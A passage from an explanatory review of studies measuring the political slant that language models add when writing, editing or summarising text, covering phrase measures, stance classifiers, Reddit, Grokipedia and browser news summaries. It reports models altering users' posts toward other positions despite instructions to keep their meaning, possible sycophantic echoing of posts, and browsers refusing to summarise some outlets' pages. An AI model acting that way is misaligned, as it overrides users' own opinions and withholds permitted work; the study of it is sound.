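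Two of their checks would carry over to the newsroom version. The first is that journalists' slant showed no significant drift before they moved. Likewise, added slant should be steady before a newspaper makes the switch. The second is that moves to more conservative papers had about as large an effect as moves to more liberal ones. Newspapers that go from B to A should therefore show the reverse of the change in those that go from A to B.

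### How large is a shift of 0.03?

A shift in slant score is easier to interpret when compared with a familiar difference. On Boxell and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, the news pages of the *Wall Street Journal* average 0.18 higher than those of the *New York Times*. A model that lowered every article's score by 0.03 would shift the articles by a sixth of that gap.

However, the same shift equals the gap between the average newspaper and the *Journal*. It is about a tenth of the standard deviation of article scores. It is also nearly as large as the change in average slant, 0.035, that Boxell and colleagues estimate would result if an all-Democratic workforce of journalists became all-Republican and nothing else about the newspapers changed. Someone writing a press release could call the shift trivial or alarming without misstating any of these numbers. Researchers should therefore choose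 the comparison before they see the results, and also report the shift in the original units.

Scoring errors usually distort the gap between two newspapers less than they distort the standard deviation of articles. They inflate the standard deviation, so a shift measured in standard deviations looks smaller when the scorer is worse. The gap is a difference between averages over thousands of articles, in which the errors mostly cancel unless the scorer is consistently wrong about one of the papers.

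But newspapers also differ in which stories they cover, whereas a model that edits an article doesn't choose the story. If half of the gap between the *Times* and the *Journal* came from their choice of stories, a shift of 0.03 would be a third of the remaining gap, which comes from how they write. Comparing the shift with the full gap would then make the model's influence look half as large as it should.

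Expressing the mean shift as a fraction of the gap between two newspapers also leaves out compression, which can be measured without using newspapers as a unit. If both papers ran their articles through a model with a slope of 0.7, the gap between their average scores would shrink by 30%, from 0.18 to about 0.13, regardless of the neutral point.

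## What have congressional phrases shown about AI-written and AI-assisted text?

A simple way to apply a phrase measure to a language model is to have the model write about politics and count how often it uses each party's phrases. Rozado (2025) did this with 28 models in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* and knew of no earlier study that had. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published the report.

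### AI-written policy advice

Rozado took two-word phrases from speeches in Congress between 2010 and 2022 and ranked them with the chi-square statistic that Gentzkow and Shapiro used. To remove congressional jargon, Rozado kept only phrases that were among the 200,000 most common in a sample of *New York Times* articles. The final lists have 1,000 phrases for each party, including "gun violence" and "minimum wage" for Democrats and "southern border" and "tax increases" for Republicans.

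Each model wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics, and 15 texts about each of 290 public figures, such as senators, judges and journalists. More than four-fifths of the texts were about people.

Rozado compared the models' phrases with each party's by using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of shares differ. Let p_j be phrase j's share of all the tracked phrases in a model's output, q_j its share in one party's speeches, and m_j the average of the two. Then

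JSD = ½ Σ p_j·log₂(p_j / m_j) + ½ Σ q_j·log₂(q_j / m_j)

The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sides have no phrases in common. A model's score is its divergence from the Democrats minus its divergence from the Republicans, so a negative score means its phrases are closer to the Democrats'.

For example, in 2005 "death tax" made up 89% of Republicans' uses of the two names for the estate tax and 15% of Democrats'. If the score were based on only these two names and a model chose "death tax" 20% of the time, its divergence would be 0.003 from the Democrats and 0.383 from the Republicans, for a score of −0.38.

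All 20 chat models scored closer to the Democrats. The six base models, which have learned to predict the next word but not to follow instructions, also scored closer to the Democrats, but their lean was much milder. Rozado also included two experimental models further trained on politically skewed text. LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic phrases than Republican ones, while RightwingGPT leaned only slightly towards the Republicans.

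The chat models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have since surpassed all of these, so the 2024 scores may not describe current models.

### Is a score of zero neutral?

The weak result for RightwingGPT is a reason to doubt the phrase measure. GPT-4o-mini rated RightwingGPT's policy recommendations mostly right-leaning, as intended, so a model can recommend right-wing policies and still score close to zero on congressional phrases.

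Rozado offers the possible explanation that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" are more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "marine corps". If so, a text with no slant would score below zero. Rozado did not have people answer the same prompts, so there is no human score to compare with the models'.

The prompts may also have pushed the scores down. One policy topic was voting rights, and "voting rights" is itself a Democratic phrase. A model that recommended stricter voter ID rules would probably still have used it. Base models often fail to follow the prompt, which may be partly why they scored closer to zero.

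Rozado tested the measure on a million articles that 48 news outlets published between 2017 and 2023, grouped by outlet and year. The scores correlated at 0.80 with ratings from AllSides, a company that places outlets on a left-right scale. This is good evidence that the measure puts large batches of news in roughly the right order. But it doesn't show which score corresponds to the political centre, because subtracting 0.1 from every outlet's score would leave the correlation unchanged.

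The zero point would matter less in a study of rewriting, which subtracts one score from another. Rozado's models had no source text to rewrite, so the results show which party's phrases they used when writing freely, not how they would change someone else's text. A model that writes "estate tax" in its own essays might leave "death tax" unchanged in a reporter's article.

### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

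In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied text that people may have written with AI help. They used phrases from the 2021 Congressional Record to score 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit, on a scale from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative).

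The researchers first sorted commenters into liberal-leaning, neutral and conservative-leaning groups by the average score of their earlier comments. They then measured how much each group's average changed after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and subtracted the change after the same date in 2021. Economists call this design difference-in-differences. The subtraction is meant to remove changes that happen every winter.

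By this calculation, ChatGPT's release moved liberal authors' comments 0.0030 to the left and conservative authors' comments 0.0026 to the right. Wang and colleagues call the effect substantial because it would move a median comment from either side into that side's most extreme 30%. But the effect is less than a tenth of the standard deviation of comment scores, 0.035. Such a small shift can change a comment's rank this much because at least half of all comments score exactly zero, so a comment with even a tiny score is more extreme than many others.

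The published coefficients also show how each group's average moved over the four periods, relative to autumn 2021.

| Period | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors |
|---|---|---|
| September–November 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021–February 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| September–November 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 |
| December 2022–February 2023 | +0.0042 | −0.0023 |

After ChatGPT's release, both groups moved left, the liberals by only 0.0001 and the conservatives by 0.0003. Nearly all of the estimated effect comes from the previous winter, when both groups moved towards the centre. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the groups diverged relative to the earlier year's pattern, not in absolute terms.

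The movement in the earlier winter is probably regression to the mean. Wang and colleagues sorted authors by what they posted between 1 June and 1 December 2021, which includes the whole of the first period in the table. One chance mention of "gun violence" that autumn could make someone count as a liberal. Both groups' averages would then drift back towards the centre once the window closed. The two periods around ChatGPT's release come long after the window, so they show no such drift. Subtracting the earlier year's drift from the almost unchanged averages around the release therefore produces a difference that looks like polarisation.

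Other results in the paper fit this explanation. Chance affects the averages of people who post little the most. Among liberals, the estimated effect was −0.0082 for the less active authors and −0.0022 for the most active. The drift towards the centre in the earlier winter was almost the same size, at 0.0084 and 0.0021. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the difference to heavier use of ChatGPT by less active authors.

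Wang and colleagues also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out a year earlier. Liberals then seemed to move 0.0033 to the right and conservatives 0.0030 to the left. They take this as evidence that there was no existing trend towards polarisation. But these shifts are as large as the effect attributed to ChatGPT, and they appear before ChatGPT existed, just as the sorting window closes.

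Sorting the authors by comments from before both autumns would largely remove the problem. Until someone does that, the study is weak evidence that ChatGPT polarised the forum.

### Which comments had AI help?

Even a sound before-and-after comparison would not show which comments people wrote with ChatGPT. To estimate which ones they did, Wang and colleagues used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019, which gives the probability that a human wrote a text. They classed the 30% of comments with the lowest probabilities as AI-assisted, so the label covers 30% of comments regardless of how many people used AI.

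The detector does not seem to work well on Reddit comments. It gave the median comment a 0.165 probability of being human, although three of the four periods came before ChatGPT's release. Wang and colleagues reproduce one comment whose author said it contained ChatGPT's answer. It scored 0.13, only a little below the median, while a quarter of all comments scored below 0.01.

They report that less active authors' comments looked more machine-written after ChatGPT's release, but this too is relative to the year before. The coefficients add up to a slight rise that winter in the comments' average probability of being human, about 0.007 for liberals and 0.008 for conservatives.

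The slant scores also agreed very little with the scores of seven trained classifiers. Wang and colleagues found positive correlations that they called "modest", but the highest was about 0.03, so the two scores shared about 0.1% of their variation. This is probably in large part because the texts are so short. The median Reddit comment has 21 words, and the phrase measure that Dutta and colleagues tested did poorly even on 800-word television segments.

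Some of the classifications are also hard to believe. The paper gives "Federal income tax" as an example of a partisan phrase for both parties. It also attributes 3.5 million of the posts and comments to conservative-leaning authors and 2.2 million to liberal-leaning authors, although the forum has a reputation for leaning left.

Averaging over millions of comments removes random errors, as Wang and colleagues point out, but not errors that differ between the periods or groups being compared.

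### Echoing the post above

Wang and colleagues propose that ChatGPT polarises discussion by writing replies that agree with the post the user is answering. They compared each user's replies after ChatGPT's release with that user's average slant in the three months before. The replies they classed as AI-assisted moved further towards the slant of the post being answered than the replies they classed as human. This shift made replies more partisan when the two users leaned the same way and more moderate when they leaned in opposite directions.

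This pattern would fit sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. But people can repeat a phrase without agreeing with the person who used it. Someone who answers a post about "gun violence" will often use those words, even to argue that new gun laws would not reduce it. The comments classed as AI-assisted were also longer on average, which gave them more chances to repeat a tracked phrase.

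Replying to a post is also a different task from rewriting a text. Someone else wrote the post, and if the user drafted a reply and asked ChatGPT to improve it, the source text would be that draft, which the researchers never saw.

### Can a model lean one way and polarise?

The models Rozado tested leaned left, while Wang and colleagues found movement both left and right. These results are compatible because Rozado measured where a model's writing falls politically when the prompt gives it no position to follow. Wang and colleagues instead measured whether two groups of people who already had positions moved apart.

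A model could spread texts apart and also move those near the centre to one side. In the straight line that relates rewrite scores to source scores, the first effect appears as a slope above 1 and the second as a shift in scores near the centre. Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, seems to show both effects. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared its biographies of American politicians with Wikipedia's. For each sentence, a trained classifier estimated the probability that the author supported conservatives, minus the probability that the author supported liberals.

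For 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, Koch and Posztos related these scores to voting records, on a scale where negative numbers are liberal and positive ones conservative. On average, the move from Wikipedia to Grokipedia changed a biography's score by

0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

The first term moves every biography to the right, and the second moves conservatives' biographies right and liberals' left. The terms cancel at a voting score of about −0.30, so Grokipedia tended to move the biographies of the most liberal Democrats left and those of more moderate Democrats right. The average for all Democrats hardly changed.

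Grokipedia's scores also rose 2.08 times as steeply with the voting record as Wikipedia's. This ratio is the slope corrected for random errors, using the voting record as the second score. However, Koch and Posztos warn that the classifier can't distinguish supporting a politician's positions from describing them. A biography that described more of a conservative's positions could therefore score further to the right without taking the politician's side.

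As a check, Koch and Posztos also counted typical Republican phrases from Congress. The phrases were more frequent in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's (P < 10⁻¹⁴), but not in its biographies of Democrats (P = 0.52). This seems to be the closest anyone has come to using a phrase measure on source texts and their rewrites. The increase for Republicans is unlikely to be due to chance, but Koch and Posztos do not report how large it was.

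It is also doubtful that Grokipedia's articles count as rewrites of Wikipedia. Grokipedia's first version labelled some of them as adapted from Wikipedia. In *Directional Semantic Drift Across Grokipedia Versions*, Batzdorfer and Tölkes (2026) found that these articles lost the label in the next version and changed enough in meaning to suggest that the model had written new ones. The model also uses other sources, and according to *What did Elon change?* (2025), Grokipedia's articles on members of Congress cite a larger share of low-quality sources than Wikipedia's do. A Republican phrase could have come from one of those sources rather than from the model's rewording of Wikipedia.

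### The missing study

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that has a model rewrite source texts under set instructions and compares partisan phrases before and after. There is therefore no direct phrase-based estimate of the slant that any model adds when it edits.

Two studies use part of the design. In one, *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2025), four older models summarised 20,344 news articles from a Democratic viewpoint, from a Republican one, and neutrally. Classifiers distinguished the neutral summaries less well from the Democratic ones than from the Republican ones, by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points depending on the issue. But the study did not compare the neutral summaries with the articles, and the partisan summaries reflect how the models portray each party's language. If the models exaggerate Republican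 language more than Democratic language, even a neutral summary will look Democratic.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared how often words appeared in students' drafts and in language models' revisions of those drafts, but they did not track partisan phrases.

The missing study could begin with speeches in Congress, which contain many tracked phrases and whose speakers' party is known. The researcher would estimate the phrase weights from other members' speeches, then have several models copy-edit, paraphrase and summarise the test speeches. News articles and opinion pieces could follow. They contain fewer of the phrases but are closer to what newsrooms give to a model.

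Recording what happens to each phrase, instead of reporting only a total score, would also help. Suppose the source texts contain 1,000 Republican and 1,000 Democratic phrases. The rewrites keep 800 of the Republican phrases and 900 of the Democratic ones, and add 20 new Republican and 40 new Democratic phrases. The Republican share falls from 50% to 46.6% (820 of 1,760). Deletions alone would have lowered it to 47.1%, so most of the shift comes from the phrases the model removed.

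These counts could also show whether a model adds its own slant or follows that of its source. If its edits have the same slant that Rozado found in free writing, it should remove more Republican phrases than Democratic ones from both sides' texts. If it follows its source, it should keep each side's phrases in that side's texts, and perhaps add more of them.

Detecting small differences would take a lot of text. If 85% of Republican phrases and 87% of Democratic phrases survive, the study needs about 4,700 uses of each party's phrases for an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It needs more if many of the uses come from the same few articles. If a newspaper used Gentzkow and Shapiro's phrases as often as the average paper in their study did, most of a year's articles from it might be enough, but a few hundred would not.

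## What have stance classifiers found when models edit people's opinions?

Researchers have used stance classifiers to compare source texts with their rewrites. In the most direct comparison, Tsirtsis and colleagues had nine language models rewrite human-written texts on 13 contested topics, such as gun control and abortion, and scored each text's stance before and after.

### How the classifier scores a post

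The scores come from embedding models, which turn a text into a list of several thousand numbers and give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. For each topic, the researchers took texts that people had labelled as in favour or against, and averaged the lists on each side to represent a typical supporting text and a typical opposing one. A new text's score depends on which of the two it resembles more.

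The measure of resemblance is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge. If f is a text's similarity to the average supporting text and g is its similarity to the average opposing one, then

score = exp(f/T) / [exp(f/T) + exp(g/T)]

The score runs from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and is 0.5 when f and g are equal. T controls how fast the score moves away from 0.5 as f and g diverge. If T is 0.05, a post with similarities of 0.60 to the supporting side and 0.62 to the opposing side scores 0.40. If an edit changes the similarities to 0.63 and 0.61, the score rises to 0.60, which moves the post from the opposing side to the supporting side.

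Tsirtsis and colleagues did this with five embedding models and averaged the five scores, giving more weight to the more accurate models. They used 20 texts from each side of each topic to set the weights and the values of T.

The resulting classifier identified the correct side for 87% of the tweets in one dataset and 90% of the single-sentence arguments in another. Among the tweets, accuracy was highest on climate change (92%) and lowest on feminism (82%). Among the arguments, it ranged from 83% on gun control to 93% on cloning. Accuracy may be slightly lower on new texts, because these figures include the texts that went into the averages. A classifier built from abortion tweets did about as well on abortion arguments as one built from the arguments themselves, so the method can work across formats. However, neither dataset contains AI-written text.

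The classifier scores texts whether or not they make an argument, and on atheism it seems to measure how religious they sound. In one tweet, the writer said people kept asking them about becoming a vicar. The tweet scored 0.23, which counts as against atheism, although the writer didn't mention whether God exists. A model's livelier version, which included a request for prayers, scored even lower, at 0.06.

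### What nine models did to other people's posts

The models' tasks were to improve tweets on abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and to turn one-sentence arguments on abortion and seven other topics into posts. The instructions for both tasks included keeping "the user's voice and meaning". Eight of the nine models have publicly available weights, and the ninth is OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. None is a current flagship.

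Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated the average shift on a topic with a mixed-effects model, the regression with a separate term for each post and prompt:

shift = average shift + effect of the post's original side + effect of the particular post + effect of the prompt + remaining error

The regression's intercept equals the average shift only if the two sides have symmetrical codes, such as −½ and ½. Suppose opposing posts move by 0.20 and supporting posts by 0.04. With symmetrical codes, the intercept is 0.12, the average of the two. If opposing posts were coded 0 and supporting posts 1, it would be 0.20, which is the shift for opposing posts alone.

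With Google's gemma-3-12b, a small open model, the average shift was statistically significant for all six tweet topics and towards support on all but atheism. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, though some of their shifts were too small to distinguish from zero.

These averages leave out the rewrites that changed sides. The table shows how often that happened for gemma-3-12b and gpt-5.6-luna. The last two rows come from the task of drafting posts from arguments.

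| Topic | Gemma: against → in favour | Gemma: in favour → against | Luna: against → in favour | Luna: in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
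| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

Gemma-3-12b turned 61% of posts opposing feminism into posts supporting it, but only 0.4% of supporting posts into opposing ones. Gpt-5.6-luna reversed far fewer posts, but the imbalance was in the same direction, with 19% of opposing posts and 0.9% of supporting posts reversed. The main estimate for gemma therefore leaves out most of its rewrites of anti-feminist posts and probably understates the shift.

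Some of the reversals are easy to see without a classifier. One tweet mocked the United Nations for finding it alarming that ice cracks in summer, and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. The rewrite by Ministral, a small model from Mistral, lost the sarcasm, reported new research on thinning Arctic ice, and ended with "#ClimateAction". The classifier's score rose from 0.21 to 0.97.

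Many of the shifts are towards positions that American Democrats tend to hold, such as support for gun control and opposition to the death penalty. But edits mostly made posts about atheism more religious, and gemma-3-12b made posts more favourable to both Clinton and Trump. A model that makes everything sound more positive could do this to both candidates without favouring either party.

The task may also matter. Gemma turned 44% of arguments against abortion into posts supporting it, compared with 17% of tweets against it. Drafting a post from an argument gives a model more freedom than improving a finished one, but the arguments and tweets also came from different sources, which could explain some of the gap.

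### Could the choice of posts explain the imbalance?

Tsirtsis and colleagues used only posts whose stance their classifier had identified correctly, so regression to the mean would produce some reversals even if the models never altered anyone's opinion. For example, an anti-feminist tweet might score 0.45 because of its odd wording, and 0.55 once a model had replaced that wording.

The classifier's error rate limits how many rewrites that keep the original opinion will be scored on the wrong side. If the scoring error for such a rewrite is unrelated to the error for the original, its chance of landing on the wrong side is the classifier's usual error rate for posts of that kind. If the rewrite keeps some of the original's error, the chance is lower, because the original was scored on the correct side.

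The classifier mislabels about 18% of posts on feminism. If its error rate were the same for both sides, regression to the mean could reverse up to about 18% of posts in each direction, but it could not produce gemma's reversal rates of 61% in one direction and 0.4% in the other.

Regression to the mean cannot account for most of gemma's reversals, even if the classifier is much worse with opposing posts. For its errors to explain gemma's results, the classifier would have to misclassify 61% of opposing posts and almost no supporting ones. That would match its overall error rate of 18% only if opposing posts made up about 30% of the dataset. Its macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives both sides equal weight, would then be about 0.72, but the reported value is 0.80.

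Gpt-5.6-luna's result is harder to interpret because its 19% is close to the classifier's overall error rate. If most of the classifier's mistakes on feminism were on opposing posts, random error alone could produce roughly 19% and 0.9%. The published accuracy figures do not rule this out.

Comparing models avoids part of the problem, since all nine edited the same posts and the same classifier scored the results. The share of anti-feminist posts that became supportive ranged from 17% for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to 61% for gemma-3-12b. On atheism, gemma's reversals were mostly towards religion, while gpt-5.6-luna's few reversals were more often towards atheism. The models' edits must differ in some way, but the difference could be in style as well as opinion, because a classifier built from human tweets might score polished, upbeat prose as supportive whatever position it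 takes.

To check the scoring, Tsirtsis and colleagues told gemma-3-12b to hold political views while editing the tweets. They used six versions of the instruction, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and compared the results with those from the ordinary prompt. The edits moved in the expected directions, most clearly on Clinton and Trump. On abortion, the shift towards support shrank and then reversed as the instruction became more conservative.

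These control rewrites show that the classifier responds when a model's edits become more liberal or conservative. Regression to the mean can't explain the differences between instructions, because every instruction was applied to the same posts. But the check doesn't show what score a neutral edit would get, because if the classifier scored every rewrite 0.05 too high, the seven averages would stay in the same order.

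A better test of the zero point would select posts by their human labels, including posts that the classifier labeled differently. It would also include rewrites by people who were careful to keep the opinion unchanged. If the classifier scored these rewrites as more supportive than the originals, researchers could subtract the difference from the models' results.

### An earlier result from speeches in Congress

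Researchers had already seen older models change the apparent politics of a text when rewriting it. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, trained classifiers to predict authors' traits from their writing. For political party, they used speeches by 710 members of Congress, from records that go back to 1873. They had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 rewrite the speeches, with prompts such as a request to rephrase the text or correct its grammar.

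After models rewrote the speeches, the classifiers labelled Republicans as Democrats much more often than the reverse. Sourati and colleagues compared the number of labels that changed in each direction, over many rounds of training and testing classifiers. The effect size, Cohen's d, was 1.35, and values above 0.8 conventionally count as large. This means that changes towards "Democrat" consistently outnumbered changes towards "Republican". Although Cohen's d usually expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, this figure does not show how far any speech moved to the left.

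The classifiers were also weak, with an average F1 score for party of 0.66 on the original speeches and 0.59 on the rewrites, compared with 0.49 for guessing. A weak classifier can default to one label when a text contains few of the cues it relies on, much as a phrase measure gives the same score to every text without partisan phrases. If that label was "Democrat", removing distinctive wording from both parties' speeches would shift the predicted labels only toward "Democrat".

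The dates of the speeches could also distort the result. A model will probably modernise the language of a speech from the 1880s, and if the Democrats in the sample spoke more recently on average, modern wording would look Democratic. The researchers balanced the sample by party, sex and age group, but do not report balancing it by date. The result is an early sign that rewriting can shift political cues in one direction, but it is not a usable estimate of how much slant a current model adds.

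### Do models edit towards their own opinions?

Tsirtsis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the opinions a model states and the edits it makes. That is too low for researchers to measure only the stated opinions and skip the rewriting.

Stated opinions accounted for about 17% of the variation in the shifts, and even this figure may be less certain than it looks. The comparison covered 30 combinations of five models and the six tweet topics, but the models behaved much alike on each topic, so the data are closer to six independent observations than to 30.

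Atheism is the clearest exception, and it shows that a model's edits can differ from its stated opinion. One tweet said that Jesus "wasn't real". Gemma-3-12b rewrote it as a post about how his story continues to inspire people, whether or not they believe in his divinity. The model may have been avoiding offence to believers, which asking for its opinion would not reveal.

Requests for essays or blog posts are closer to editing than opinion questions are, because the model is writing for a user. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) combined 212 political issues with 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations with chatbots. They framed each issue neutrally, positively and negatively, which gave 2.49 million prompts, and tested eight models from late 2024 on a sample of them.

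Llama 3.1 70B classified each response on a five-point scale from only positive to only negative, or marked it as a refusal. Its macro F1 was 0.77 on 500 responses that the researchers had labelled by hand. Most of its mistakes were between neighbouring grades, such as "only" and "mostly" positive, and it almost never confused support with opposition.

Röttger and colleagues counted a model as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its responses to the neutral prompts fell in the same category. Every model had a default stance on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212, and 111 of those stances were positive or negative rather than neutral. Some default stances are uncontroversial, since 25 of the issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy. On a subset of 20 issues, however, all eight models were much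 closer to Democratic voters' opinions than to Republican voters'.

The models in Röttger and colleagues' study, like those in Rozado's, had no source text to change. But Röttger and colleagues also found that stronger default stances were harder to override with a prompt that framed the issue positively or negatively. An opinionated source text may work like such a prompt. If it does, edits should change opinions most where the model's default is strong and the writer disagrees with it. Tsirtsis and colleagues' results on feminism seem to fit this prediction, but nobody seems to have tested it by measuring both default stances and edits for the same models and issues.

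### Essays by people who could use a model

In a real writing session, people can reject a model's suggestions or ignore it. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini to use however they liked. Of these, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and the other 27 had it generate much of their text.

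GPT-4o then judged whether each essay answered yes, answered no or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among the heavy users than among the 45 people without access. The researchers conclude that essays written mostly by a model fail to convey what their authors think.

This comparison alone doesn't show that heavier use of the model made essays more neutral, because people chose how much to use it. Someone with no strong opinion about money and happiness might be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, and would probably have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem. If light users wrote neutral essays as often as people without access, the increase in neutral essays across all 55 would be about 34%. If self-selection explained the entire result, the increase would be close to zero.

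A move toward neutrality, unlike a move to one side, makes the essays' stances more alike, and this change might not show up in the average stance.

### Essays with a human revision for comparison

Abdulhai and colleagues used embeddings to show that models moved the 86 student essays on self-driving cars further than the students' own revisions did, and in a common direction. The models also replaced more words. The students' revisions mostly differed from their drafts by 0.2 to 0.3 on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Rozado used for phrases. Claude Haiku, which changed the essays least of the three models, averaged 0.48 when the prompt asked for a general revision.

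The prompts explain some of the difference. Abdulhai and colleagues report large changes even for "minimal" edits, but their prompt for these told the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, which didn't limit it to small changes. The prompt for grammar edits was closer to a request for copy-editing. When the models also received an expert's comments on the draft, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini moved the essays about three times as far as without them. Much of the change in the grammar edits therefore seems to be a response to the comments.

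The study doesn't measure the direction of the opinions either. Embeddings can show that the essays moved together, but they can't show that the essays moved towards either side of the debate without reference points for both. Abdulhai and colleagues base their claim that the revisions favoured self-driving cars on reading examples.

Researchers could test the claim with a stance classifier. The students wrote for or against self-driving cars, so researchers could average the embeddings of the drafts on each side and score every revision against the two averages. For each essay, they could then subtract the student revision's score from the model revision's score. Both revisions started from the same draft and comments, so the difference would measure how much further the model moved the essay than the student did.

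### From single edits to whole platforms

Small edits could have larger effects if many people read and respond to one another's edited posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled a network in which each user's opinion is a weighted average of their initial opinion and the edited posts of others. If everyone gives their initial opinion a weight of λ, and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the long-run shift in average opinion is (1 − λ) / [1 − m(1 − λ)] times the shift from one round of editing, where m is the compression slope. With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.7, the long-run shift is 1.37 times as large. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 accounts, with 60% of users applying gemma-3-12b's edits on abortion, the long-run shift reached 8.9 times the one-round shift under some assumptions. The opinions were simulated, and the model assumes that users who adopt the tool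 accept every edit.

The instructions a platform gives its model can also affect the stance of its output. The same researchers reproduced X's "Explain this post" feature, in which the chatbot Grok adds context to a post, and applied it to 78 tweets about abortion from 2016. GPT-5.4 judged the stance of each of Grok's 1,170 claims. Grok supported posts against abortion more often than posts in favour of it, by an estimated 24 percentage points (95% credible interval, 9 to 38). X had instructed Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives" if necessary. When the researchers removed the guideline containing that phrase, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

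## What happens to slant when models summarise or rewrite the news?

Web browsers can now summarise a news article on request, so some readers may see only the model's version. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested Google Chrome (which uses Gemini), Microsoft Edge (which uses Copilot) and Perplexity's Comet. In February and March 2026, they used scripts to open political articles from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right, and request each browser's default summary. This produced 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles.

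OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rated every article and summary on three measures: ideological bias, from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right), and stance towards Democrats and towards Republicans, each as negative, neutral or positive. On 100 texts, its ratings matched a human annotator's 80%, 92% and 82% of the time, respectively. The table shows how often slanted articles got more neutral summaries, averaged over the three browsers.

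| GPT-5.2's rating of the article | Articles | More neutral summary |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 2,919 | 28.3% |
| Right-leaning | 2,477 | 33.3% |
| Favourable to Democrats | 752 | 34.9% |
| Hostile to Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% |
| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | 41.2% |
| Hostile to Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% |

About 95% of ideologically neutral articles got neutral summaries.

The judge is wrong a fifth of the time, so regression to the mean would produce some of this movement even if the summaries had the same slant as the articles. Comparing all the articles with all the summaries cancels much of the error, because the judge's mistakes go in both directions. The averages and standard deviations below come from the study's published label counts and treat the steps between labels as equal.

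| | Average ideological score | Standard deviation | Rated neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | −0.019 | 0.66 | 60.8% |
| Edge summaries | −0.063 | 0.51 | 74.8% |
| Chrome summaries | −0.007 | 0.58 | 67.9% |
| Comet summaries | −0.004 | 0.63 | 62.7% |

Edge clearly compressed the differences between articles, Chrome did so less, and Comet hardly did. Comet's summaries were more neutral than the originals for about a fifth of the slanted articles, but the number of neutral texts rose by only 261, so several hundred neutral articles must have received slanted summaries.

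The directional shifts were small. Edge moved the average article 0.044 points to the left on a scale four points wide, and the other two browsers moved it about 0.01 to the right.

The shifts on some topics were larger than these averages. Among neutral articles on immigration, 10% got left-leaning summaries and 2% got right-leaning ones. On Israel and the Middle East, the browsers neutralised 45% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones, which moved the coverage to the right.

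Xia and colleagues had also planned to include Breitbart and ZeroHedge, but the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages. Comparing summaries with articles cannot detect that kind of omission.

### Why did articles favourable to Republicans change more?

All three browsers neutralised articles favourable to Republicans more often than articles hostile to them. The rates were 53% and 24% in Edge, 40% and 24% in Chrome, and 31% and 20% in Comet. The browsers showed no comparable gap for Democrats.

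The summaries were slightly less negative about Republicans than the articles were, despite an apparent bias against them. The average browser neutralised a larger share of favourable articles than of hostile ones, but hostile articles outnumbered favourable ones by five to one, so it neutralised about 950 hostile articles and 340 favourable ones. If a negative stance counts as −1 and a positive one as 1, the average stance towards Republicans rose from −0.24 in the articles to about −0.21 in the summaries. The average stance towards Democrats rose from −0.10 to about −0.07, so the gap between the parties hardly changed. At a newspaper that mostly praised Republicans, the same rates would make the coverage less favourable to them.

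To explain the difference in rates, Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles and their 60 summaries. They found that praise tended to come through framing, emphasis and one-sided quotation, which a summary easily loses. Criticism was more often the substance of the story, so the summary kept it.

That would predict the same gap for Democrats. But Xia and colleagues also noticed that articles hostile to Republicans usually criticised them throughout, while criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in articles that favoured Republicans. The labels fit this pattern, since 27% of the articles hostile to Democrats also favoured Republicans, and only 14% of those hostile to Republicans also favoured Democrats. The explanation is plausible but rests on five articles of each kind.

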